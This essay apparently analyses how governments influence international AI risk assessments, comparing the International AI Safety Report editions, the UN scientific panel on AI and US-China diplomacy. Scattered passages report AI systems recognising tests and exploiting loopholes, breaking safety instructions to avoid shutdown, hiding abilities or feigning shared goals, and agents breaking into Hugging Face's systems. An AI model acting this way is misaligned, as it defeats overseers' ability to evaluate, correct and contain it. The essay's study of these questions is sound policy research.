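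American researchers continued to work on the report. Nine of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition, not counting Bengio, worked at American universities. They did not need a government nomination because Bengio chooses the writers.

China's nominee, Yi Zeng, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution. He was on the panel for the interim and first full editions and was still listed in July 2025. Two researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were senior advisers on all three editions. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, reviewed the January 2025 edition, but the 2026 edition lists no Chinese company among its reviewers.

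The interim edition contains no objection from Zeng. When the 2026 edition came out, China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, quoted Bengio and lead writer Stephen Clare on the pace of AI progress. China may have been comfortable with the text from the start, or Zeng may have privately asked for changes and got them.

### Ireland's objections

Seoighe has spoken more openly about the process. Before the interim edition came out, he promised "broad" guidance for policymakers in Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*. But he was the only panel member whose objections the edition printed.

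He first objected that the tone was "excessively negative". He thought the language could make the outlook for humanity seem bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He did not dispute any particular finding. In his second objection, he asked for later editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democracy and the spread of information, and to discuss human rights assessments.

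In January 2025 he told Silicon Republic that Ireland had raised the omission of human rights from earlier drafts and that "the team in the UK" had addressed it in later ones. He added that Susan Leavy, one of the Irish experts, had joined the core writing group, though the published edition lists her as a senior adviser.

This is the clearest public case of a nominee changing the text. It is hard to square with the UK government's claim that there was "no industry or government influence over the content", unless "influence" means control. But Seoighe was passing on academics' concerns, and the change added a relevant subject. If the same academics had written to Bengio directly, nobody would have called it government influence.

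Others involved were more positive. The UK government's press release on the interim edition quotes Nuria Oliver, Spain's nominee, who called it the "most comprehensive and balanced" report of its kind. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that the chief scientist of CSIRO, the national science agency that employed Australia's nominee at the time, found it "brave and insightful". Praise from contributors in a press release is weak evidence that the process worked.

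### How the three editions differ

The contents pages give a rough idea of how much space each subject received. The percentages are shares of the chapter on risks.

| Subject | Interim, May 2024 | First full, January 2025 | Second full, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 3 pages (11%) | 10 pages (10%) | 8 pages (15%) |
| Biological weapons | 2 pages (7%) | 9 pages (9%) | 7 pages (13%) |
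| Labour | 3 pages (11%) | 9 pages (9%) | 5 pages (10%) |
| Open-weight models | No section | 8 pages (8%) | 6 pages, in the chapter on managing risks |

The writers dropped several other subjects in 2026, so loss of control and biological weapons took up larger shares of the chapter. The larger shares do not necessarily mean that the writers were more worried about these risks. The order of subjects hardly changed. All three editions go from malicious use to malfunctions to wider effects on society, with loss of control last among the malfunctions.

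The wording changed more. On loss of control, the interim edition reported "broad consensus" that current AI lacked the necessary capabilities, but expert disagreement about the plausibility and timing of such scenarios. The 2026 summary states directly that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks", but adds that they are improving in relevant areas. It also reports that AI models more often recognise when they are being tested and find loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities. That warning follows new evidence, but it is less clear why the passage no longer mentions disagreement among experts.

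The definition of loss of control also changed. In 2024, it meant that society could "no longer meaningfully constrain" AI systems, even if they were clearly causing harm. In 2026, it meant that systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The new definition seems stricter, because an AI system that a reckless company still controls might meet the old one but not the new one. A stricter definition makes it easier to conclude that current systems pose no such risk. The 2026 summary does not explain the change.

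On the risk of biological weapons, the report came close to reversing the burden of proof between 2024 and 2026, from requiring evidence of danger to requiring evidence of safety. The 2024 report found "no strong evidence" that current systems posed this risk, and the few available studies did not clearly show that AI helped people obtain pathogens more easily than an internet search would. The 2026 report said that several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The change came about because the companies had run tests and acted on the results. But the 2026 report also acknowledged that it is hard to judge how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still protect the public.

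The passage on jobs became firmer about automation and less reassuring about its effects. The 2024 edition said that AI had "the potential to automate a very wide range of tasks" and that "many economists" expected new jobs to offset the losses, possibly completely. The 2026 edition said that AI "will likely automate" many cognitive tasks and that only "some" economists expected new jobs to make up for the losses, while others argued that employment and wages could fall significantly. It cited early evidence of weaker demand for young workers in a few occupations, such as writing, but no effect on overall employment. This evidence can explain a little more concern, but not why "many economists" became "some". Economists may have changed their minds, or the report may have drawn on different ones. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the International Monetary Fund was a senior adviser to the first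 two editions but not the third, though there is no sign that this affected the wording.

Open-weight models are AI models that anyone can download and run. The interim edition had no section on them, and Bengio listed the subject among the additions in the first full edition. That edition covered their impact on AI risks in its chapter on risks, but the 2026 edition moved the section to the chapter on managing risks. The 2026 summary mentions their benefits for research and business, especially for people with fewer resources, before warning that developers cannot recall them and that users can more easily remove their safeguards. Governments disagree about how open AI should be, and India's minister for information technology called for "responsible openness" in a foreword to the 2026 edition. This disagreement may have influenced the section's move, but the move could just as well have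 been an editor's decision, and the report gives no reason for it.

The rules do not include a fixed scale of certainty like the IPCC's, so nobody can say how much more certain "will likely" is than "has the potential to".

### What the scope leaves out

The interim edition excluded military uses such as autonomous weapons because other forums deal with them. That passage concerned specialised AI, which the report does not cover anyway, but none of the three contents pages has a section on how armed forces might use general-purpose AI either. The report does discuss cyberattacks by groups associated with states, but it is not a source on how AI could make a war between major powers more likely.

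Another rule forbids policy recommendations. Bengio notes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the interim edition makes none, "as requested". Its conclusion comes close to making one, though, using the precautionary principle to argue that there was "an urgent need to broker consensus" on the risks and to devote resources to studying and reducing them. The 2026 summary is more even-handed. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The summary does not explain this considerable change in framing.

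The sources also limit what the writers can include. The interim edition relied on published work of "high quality", some of it not peer reviewed. Pouget and colleagues point out that it could not use classified or proprietary data, although AI companies keep much of the most current information to themselves. Bengio also kept companies out of the interim edition's review to avoid conflicts of interest. Companies reviewed both later editions, but commenting on a draft does not require them to reveal what their unreleased models can do.

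The largest omissions came in 2026, when Bengio narrowed the report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. This removed the sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the global divide in AI research. The environment section had been the longest on any risk in the previous edition, at 11 pages. Bengio writes that the change followed "extensive consultation" and that a narrower report would complement the new UN panel. The explanation is reasonable, but he does not say whom he consulted.

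Ireland had asked for more on human rights, but the subjects dropped included bias and privacy. The global divide matters most to countries without large AI companies, and Bengio had said in 2024 that he would like the next edition to discuss it in more detail. These governments could not have prevented the change because the chair decides the scope, whereas at the IPCC or IPBES they could have argued over the outline.

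### Comments that nobody outside can read

The IPCC publishes government comments and the authors' replies, so Crippa and Bayer could test for favouritism. None of the three editions of the International AI Safety Report prints the panel's comments, apart from Ireland's two objections. Outsiders therefore cannot measure how much the nominees influence the text. The public record shows that nominees asked for changes and got at least one, but not how often this happened, which governments succeeded, or whether the changes made the findings weaker or more accurate.

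The contents pages of the two later editions list no section for differing views. Perhaps the writers satisfied everyone, or perhaps members preferred not to object in public. An American official may have helped shape a text that the US government then declined to support, and readers cannot identify any sentence that changed as a result.

Since the secretariat already collects the comments, publishing them with the writers' replies would take little extra work. Some nominees might become less frank, but the secretariat could remove their names and still let researchers see what kinds of changes governments wanted.

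### Too alarming or too cautious

Seoighe's complaint about the report's tone is the main criticism from inside the project that it is too alarming. Pouget and colleagues similarly argue that many countries care at least as much about AI's benefits as its risks, and may not act on a report that covers only the risks. The report's writers answer that they chose to cover risks because people need to manage them to enjoy the benefits. Seoighe later defended this focus, telling Silicon Republic that the aim was to ask "what can go wrong?"

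Bengio has publicly warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but the people he appointed do not all share his view. They include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who think many claims about AI are exaggerated, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have given warnings similar to Bengio's. The rules also require the report to explain where experts disagree and why. Both the appointments and this rule address the worry a sceptic might reasonably have about Bengio's power over the text.

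This requirement lets the writers discuss extreme risks without agreeing on how likely they are. The IPCC could have done the same for sea-level rise in 2007, but it published no estimate for rapid ice loss. The disadvantage is that readers may conclude that nobody knows anything. Computer Weekly's story on the interim edition, for example, stressed that experts did not agree on some of the biggest risks. The 2026 edition is somewhat more concrete. It includes forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, from stagnation to rapid acceleration. But these cover what AI will be able to do, not the probability of a catastrophe.

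The stronger evidence that the report is too cautious comes from Bengio. Writing of the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI published early results for a new model, o3, which did far better than earlier models on several difficult tests. One result was a breakthrough that Bengio and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note telling readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risks were assessed. Under the IPCC's procedures, a chair could hardly have added such a warning within weeks without asking governments.

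The 2026 edition also became outdated quickly. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) an assessment of how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio, who also co-chairs that UN panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

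This does not strictly contradict the February statement that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The UN panel defines loss of control more broadly, to include any situation where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, and it does not predict a severe one. But a policymaker who had read only the February summary would probably not have expected such an incident that summer.

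## The UN scientific panel on AI

When governments set up the UN's AI panel, they kept control of what it would study but gave up most of their influence over the wording of its reports. They negotiated the mandate for seven months in 2025, and the General Assembly appointed all 40 members in a single vote in February 2026. The panel published its first report that July, apparently without showing governments a draft.

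### Seven months of drafts

In September 2024, UN member states agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a declaration on digital technology, to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue, an annual meeting on AI governance. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the details. An early text, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), combined governments' requests from two consultations. It listed three tasks for the panel: to assess AI regularly, to look for emerging developments and give early warnings, and to start research on gaps in countries' capacity.

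Resolution 79/325, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 26 August 2025, kept only the assessments. The panel must produce one report a year by "synthesizing and analysing existing research" and may add briefs on particular themes. Relying on existing research makes early warnings harder to give, because a new danger may appear inside an AI company long before anyone publishes research on it.

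The drafts in between varied widely in how much influence they gave governments. The March and May rows of this table rely on *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, two summaries by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy.

| Text (2025) | Who chooses the members | How governments can influence the panel's work |
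|---|---|---|
| February paper | A selection committee oversees open nominations | The Global Dialogue can suggest subjects |
| March draft | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; the General Assembly elects 40 advisers | The advisers join working groups and contribute to reports |
| May draft | A committee of 20, half nominated and elected by states and half appointed by the Secretary-General | A new body under the General Assembly meets twice a year and gives the panel input |
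| June drafts | The Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly appoints the members | The General Assembly gives its views once a year, or up to twice in the later draft |
| August resolution | As in June | Up to twice a year |

The March draft would have involved governments most directly in the reports, because advisers they elected would have worked on them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at Oxford University, proposed an advisory council of 40 member states alongside the experts, to give the panel political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility. Governments chose neither. Under the resolution, they can question the co-chairs in the General Assembly but not take part in drafting the reports.

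Governments were less willing to give up the choice of members. Global Partners Digital (2025), an organisation that works on human rights in digital policy, liked the appointment committee in the May draft and called the next version "a clear regression". The first June draft of the UN General Assembly text had a serious weakness, because it only encouraged candidates to declare conflicts of interest. The next draft, a week or more later, made these declarations compulsory. Governments would still have had a role in selection under the appointment committee, because they would have filled half of its seats.

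Negotiators also revised the rules on nominations and membership limits. In June they wanted the Secretary-General to consider nominations from member states "and other nominations". The UN General Assembly draft of 17 July mentioned neither, and the August resolution restored only the nominations from member states. Negotiators introduced a limit of two members per nationality in late June, replaced it in July with a limit of two per affiliation, and included both limits in August. The drafts do not show which governments asked for these changes.

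### How military AI dropped out

The February paper did not mention military uses of AI. In the first June draft, the words "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the 24 June draft was the first to limit the UN General Assembly resolution itself, with text that "focuses on" non-military AI. The July draft was stricter and applied the limit to the panel's activities, and the final resolution kept this wording.

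The panel's scope excluded military AI before the Secretary-General invited applications in October. An expert on autonomous weapons could join the panel but could not write about them in its reports. There may have been an innocent reason for the exclusion, since the Compact already had the same limit and other UN forums discuss military AI. But the panel's members could not have reversed it, whoever had nominated them.

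The limit also affected how the panel framed biological and similar threats, because the panel could not discuss their military side. The passages on these threats in the United Nations report of July 2026 refer to "novice private actors", "private actors" and "non-State actors". Readers could easily conclude that only criminals and terrorists might misuse AI in this way. The panel does not explain the limit until page 45.

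### From 2,600 candidates to 40

Under the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, any expert could apply by sending a form and a CV of up to three pages by 31 October 2025. Government nominees still had to apply to be eligible. Work on the panel is unpaid.

In the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, Secretary-General António Guterres said three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. He did not say how they ranked candidates or how many of the 40 members had a government's backing. IPBES, by contrast, publishes who nominated each of its authors.

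The panel accepted about one in 65 candidates, while the IPCC is now accepting more than one in six nominees. With so many candidates, the selectors' judgement has more influence on who is chosen, and a government's nomination has less. But the selectors also have ties to governments. Member states govern two of the selecting bodies, the ITU and UNESCO, and the third now runs the panel's secretariat.

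Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly voted on it eight days later. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and two against, with two abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

The United States had asked for the recorded vote. Its representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The objection is weak against the panel. UN News' *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* points out that the panel cannot set rules or enforce standards. The objection makes more sense against the Dialogue, where governments discuss what the rules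 should be. Less than six months earlier, the Assembly had adopted the resolution creating both bodies without a vote.

Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said this person helped manage a leading state-owned bank and had close links with other Russian institutions, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. But the Assembly was voting on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one candidate without rejecting the other 39.

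At the meeting, China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that a vote had been called. Britain urged the panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

### How this differs from appointment by states

A government can appoint a scientist of its choice to UNSCEAR. To get her onto the AI panel, it has to persuade her to apply, UN officials have to choose her from thousands of applicants, and the General Assembly has to vote for her appointment. Governments also have trouble keeping people off the panel. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on it although their government voted against the whole list.

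Governments keep some influence as a group. The Assembly can refuse to appoint a list, which gives the Secretary-General a reason to avoid candidates whom many states would oppose. Someone with strong views about a powerful country might therefore be left off the list, and outsiders could not tell. There is no public evidence that this happened in 2026.

The members come from 37 countries. Fifteen members are from Western Europe and the countries the UN groups with it, such as the United States, Canada and Australia. Ten are from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. IISD reports that only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. UN News' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* counts 19 women and 21 men.

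The cap has its largest effect on the two leading AI powers. The panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, yet together they have a tenth of the seats. The cap prevents a few rich countries from dominating the panel as they dominate the authorship of IPCC summaries. It may also leave the panel short of people with inside knowledge of the most advanced systems, though nationality is a poor guide to who has it. Mennatallah El-Assady, the Egyptian member, for example, works at ETH Zurich in Switzerland. If authors favour the country they work in, as Crippa and Bayer suspected of IPCC authors, a cap on nationality only partly addresses that bias.

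The members' fields fall into three broad groups: core technical AI; applied AI, safety and infrastructure; and policy, ethics and impact. Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that they come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. The panel's report lists their names and countries but not their employers. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The resolution requires donations to be published, but not these disclosures. Readers of the report can therefore see that Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund paid for some of the panel's work, but not which members work for ministries or AI companies.

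### Catastrophic risk in the July report

The United Nations panel presented its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. In the executive summary, the panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It states that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking" and that nobody can scientifically guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

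In the main text, the panel says it expects this problem to grow because developers are giving AI agents more freedom to act, and current oversight cannot reliably detect a system that hides its abilities or only pretends to share its developers' goals. Developers also reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, and the panel adds that people will find it harder to control systems that might eventually outsmart them.

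These are firm statements for a UN document, but they are short. Counting pages in the United Nations report's 36 pages of main text gives a rough idea of its priorities:

| Subject | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Information, human rights, culture and children | 9 pages |
| Concentration of AI and unequal access to it | 4 pages |
| AI agents, security and the environment | 4 pages |
| Uses in science, health, education and farming | 3 pages |
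| Economy and jobs | 1.5 pages |

The panel's passages on loss of control, deception and AI systems that recognise when they are being tested would together fill only about a page. Biological weapons get one paragraph in a list of evidence gaps and a clause in a box about cyberattacks. The panel writes that AI is steadily lowering the expertise people need to develop and use engineered pathogens, but that the extent of the risk remains "poorly understood". The International AI Safety Report had given loss of control and biological weapons far more space that February.

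The panel discusses cyberattacks in the most concrete detail. It describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On a test of reproducing known software flaws, the best models succeeded 83% of the time, up from 23% a year earlier. The panel explains that the same skill helps both attackers and defenders, and that developers had therefore restricted access to these models.

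Governments' priorities may partly explain these proportions. The panel's report goes to the Global Dialogue, and the resolution's themes for that dialogue include human rights, open-source software and gaps in capacity. Safety shares a single item with security and trustworthiness. But most members come from countries that use AI built elsewhere, and they might have written at length about unequal access anyway. The subject also deserves the space, since the panel finds that most countries cannot inspect or adapt the systems they depend on.

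Length is also an imperfect guide to emphasis. At the launch, co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, gave three headlines, including that "control is not guaranteed".

The larger weakness is that the July report is vague about catastrophic outcomes. Its first example of a possible one is malicious use by novices, in areas ranging from fraud and financial manipulation to biotechnology. An engineered pandemic would be far larger in scale than a wave of online scams, and a government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know which one the panel means. The report also doesn't explain how loss of control could lead to mass deaths, and it doesn't define the term, though the panel published a definition in September.

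### "The floor of our concern"

At the launch, Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to the United Nations transcript. She explained that when 40 scientists have to agree, they "build toward the center" rather than drift towards the most alarming claim, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation.

This is very close to what Patt predicted about climate assessments that need consensus. It also means the caution did not have to come from governments. Ressa said differences between nations had not been the hardest part, and that scientists from every region had reached the same conclusions. She had an interest in presenting the panel as united, but no obvious reason to volunteer that its report understated its members' concern.

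The panel describes its mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreement, but it does this much better for economics than for catastrophe. On growth, the United Nations report sets out rival forecasts, from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold and wages fall sharply. It also reports that a group of experts disagreed more about how the economy would respond than about how fast AI would advance. On loss of control, the report gives no range of views and no probability, only a reference to what "some forecasters expect".

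Loss of control is also missing from the panel's list of areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". The list includes productivity, jobs, pathogens and the environment. The panel presents these only as examples, so the omission may mean little. But experts disagree widely about how likely a serious loss of control is, and a reader of the list would not learn this.

Readers also cannot tell what individual members think. According to the disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus" and members need not endorse every point, but there are no footnotes recording dissent, as there were in UNSCEAR's 1958 report. The AI panel describes a three-day meeting and more than 60 online ones but does not explain how its members settled their differences, although Britain had asked for such an explanation.

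### Advice the panel may not give

The February paper had no ban on policy advice, and CADE's summary of the May draft mentions only "policy-relevant" reports. By June the negotiators had added the word "non-prescriptive". At the United Nations launch, a journalist from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio, the other co-chair, replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role and would make its work "very politicized". Ressa said this restraint made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

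Guterres, who was under no such restriction, had already told governments at the same event: "do not wait."

The United Nations panel did not keep strictly to the rule. In its report, it writes that AI agents are a change "that demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, and suggests that a fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help poorer countries. These last two suggestions would give the UN a larger role, which is at least as likely to reflect who hosts and staffs the panel as who nominated its members.

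The panel was more restrained on catastrophic risk. It wrote that coordinated international action on shared standards "could mitigate risks" by preventing a race to the bottom. It did not discuss what those standards might contain, or whether developers should stop building systems they cannot reliably control.

### Did governments see the text?

Guterres told reporters on 1 July that the assessment was going to every government "this morning", the same day it was released to the public. The panel's account of how it wrote the report includes no review by governments, and the panel says it had "full discretion" over the content. Ressa said the writing took about a month and a half, which would have left little time for the rounds of comments that the IPCC and IPBES organise. Members have also promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government.

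UN staff worked much more closely on the text than governments did. The United Nations report credits nine rapporteurs from UN bodies, including UNESCO and the human rights office, and three people who helped with editing and drafting. The editors answered to the panel rather than to the UN on matters of substance, which is a sensible safeguard. The report contains no similar assurance about the rapporteurs.

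Governments can still put pressure on the panel between reports. Under the resolution, the UN General Assembly can decide whether to continue or change the panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at the session beginning in 2027. The panel also depends on voluntary donations, since the resolution provides secretariat support only "within existing resources". Members who want the panel to survive therefore have some reason to avoid offending large groups of states, even if no government comments on a draft.

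### After July

The report's figures run only to May 2026 and were soon out of date. The panel reported a top score of 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. In November, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74% with the help of software tools.

An annual report can't keep up with changes like this, so the power to issue thematic briefs is important. In July, the United Nations panel suggested subjects for briefs that included the environment, child safety, space and financial markets, but not loss of control or biological weapons. Within three months, it had announced its assessment of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Governments had removed the words "early warnings" from the mandate in 2025, but the resolution still let the panel choose that subject without asking them.

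## Choosing experts to assess catastrophic AI risk among rival states

Experts on catastrophic AI risk have less public evidence to work with than climate scientists, who have decades of public measurements. The AI systems they assess may be only months old, and the companies that built them hold much of the evidence. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a column about safety in China's AI industry, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6% of them, or about 31. Chinese companies have recently become more open. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included tests by outsiders, and DeepSeek commissioned an outside test of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.

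Choosing experts differently would not give them access to tests that companies keep private. Bayer and Crippa name AI among the technical fields in which international organisations need so much information from states that they may be hard to shield from government influence. With AI, companies hold more of the information than states do. But most of the leading companies are American or Chinese, so those two governments could also influence an assessment without nominating anyone, by pressing the companies to share information or keep it secret.

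### What each government would like a report to find

The Trump administration wants American companies to stay ahead in AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called their lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

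Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China wants the United States to loosen those restrictions. Pakistan, a founding member of an AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July 2026, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, judged that Chinese leaders had signalled concern about safety but prioritised innovation and economic growth.

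These interests suggest how each government might react to some possible findings. The table is guesswork, since neither government has published such a list.

| Possible finding | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Users can easily remove the safeguards from open-weight models | Welcome, because it supports warnings about Chinese models | Unwelcome, because Chinese companies release many of the best ones |
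| The most capable systems are the hardest to control | Unwelcome, because American companies build most of them | Welcome, unless it also covers Chinese systems |
| Limits on chip exports slow down dangerous development | Welcome | Unwelcome |
| Competition between countries leads developers to neglect safety | Unwelcome, because it undermines the case for staying ahead | Welcome if it blames the United States, unwelcome if it means slowing down |

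Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks on AI risk because it feared losing the AI race. Thorbecke writes that Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering. An American expert who warns about losing control of AI may therefore be distrusted in China even if her government had no part in appointing her.

### What the two governments agreed in autumn 2026

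Trump hosted Xi in Washington in September, and their governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) includes both governments' official descriptions, which are almost identical. Both say that the dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", and neither names a risk. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese description still calls it AI. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel.

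The two leaders also gave conflicting public accounts of their shared position on AI. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Hours later, standing next to him, Xi said that AI development should always be under human control. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) describes China's account of the talks, which adds that the two countries can jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

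Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a story from China's state news agency. Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that he warned regulation could hamper innovation.

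Bessent said, more specifically, that both leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. The Chinese story leaves this out. If Bessent is right, the leaders' most concrete agreement is about military AI, which the UN panel may not study.

Almost anyone can accept the goal of keeping AI "always under human control", including people who think it already is and people who think developers are about to lose control of it. The day before Xi used the phrase in Washington, Bengio told the Security Council that the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". The word "demonstrably" sets a much harder standard, because somebody has to produce evidence that AI remains under control.

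### Would rivals prefer vague warnings?

If Washington and Beijing both had to approve a sentence about loss of control, they might reject "Developers have no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems", which is roughly what the UN panel wrote in July. They could probably both accept "Experts disagree about whether AI systems could escape human control". The second sentence is also true, but it would let Washington argue that regulation is premature and Beijing argue that safety is no reason to withhold chips.

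Hai found that opponents at the UN clash slightly less over uncertain climate science, which gives this argument some support. But few of the country pairs he studied were as powerful as these two, and applying his result to AI is speculative.

However, an AI system that escaped control would probably endanger the country that built it at least as much as its rivals. Coal is different, because the country that burns it gets the electricity while much of the damage falls on other countries and later generations. Each government also has reason to fear its rival's mistakes, and a clear public warning might make that rival more careful.

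China's record fits this argument better than its complaints about fearmongering suggest. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, telling the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI campaigns for international limits on AI, so it had reason to look for encouraging quotations. But China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from September 2026, also explicitly includes loss of control. Thorbecke thinks the Communist Party has little incentive to allow autonomous machines that threaten its rule.

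Still, a government can want to know about a danger without wanting a public report on it. The incident channel would let Washington and Beijing warn each other privately. Before the September summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, saw a possible opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks, but Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement.

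The 1958 radiation report may be a better guide to assessing AI risk than climate politics, because the danger came from the rivals' own weapons. The rivals' scientists agreed that even the smallest dose could do harm, but they did not agree to call for an end to testing. A report on AI that both powers could accept might similarly state clearly that people could lose control of AI, but stay vague about whose systems are most dangerous and what should be done about them.

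### Scientists whom no government nominated

The Safe AI Forum, a private organisation, runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists without asking governments to nominate them. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met, and credits Pugwash with helping to achieve the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The UN's information service credits UNSCEAR for the same treaty, so such claims deserve some caution.

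The Dialogues' statements warn directly of catastrophe. In 2023, the first group of signers called for coordinated action to stop uncontrolled AI development from "posing unacceptable risks to humanity". CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reproduces the text, which also says governments have a responsibility to "rein in reckless competition". IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a 2024 meeting in Venice, says that AI surpassing human intelligence is likely within decades and that many experts expect it imminently. Futurism quotes its main warning, that loss of human control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes".

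Two years later, the UN panel, whose members needed the General Assembly's approval, also warned of "catastrophic outcomes." The two texts' warnings are about equally strong, but their recommendations differ more, because the UN panel could not tell governments to rein in competition. The American and UN radiation reports of the 1950s differed in much the same way, since only the American report recommended a maximum dose.

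However, the Dialogues and the official reports are not independent of each other. The signers that the research organisation FAR.AI lists in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* include Bengio, who chairs the AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Andrew Yao, a senior adviser on all three editions of the AI Safety Report, signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice. He is also dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which IDAIS names as a partner in hosting its July 2025 meeting in Shanghai. The similar wording may therefore partly reflect the views of people who took part in both.

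Self-selection also biases these statements towards alarm. The Dialogues aim to reduce extreme risks, so scientists who think such risks are exaggerated are less likely to attend, and those who do attend can refuse to sign. The statements show that some eminent Chinese and Western scientists agree with each other, but not what share of AI researchers agree with them. Governments can still influence participants they did not nominate. A professor at a Chinese state university probably could not keep attending if the authorities objected, and an American who depends on federal grants may also be careful.

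The Singapore Consensus of 2025 is milder and has closer ties to governments. It came out of a conference hosted by Singapore, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the participants included government representatives and researchers from universities and AI companies. The drafters started from existing work, including the International AI Safety Report, and revised the text through several rounds of comments to find points of "broad consensus".

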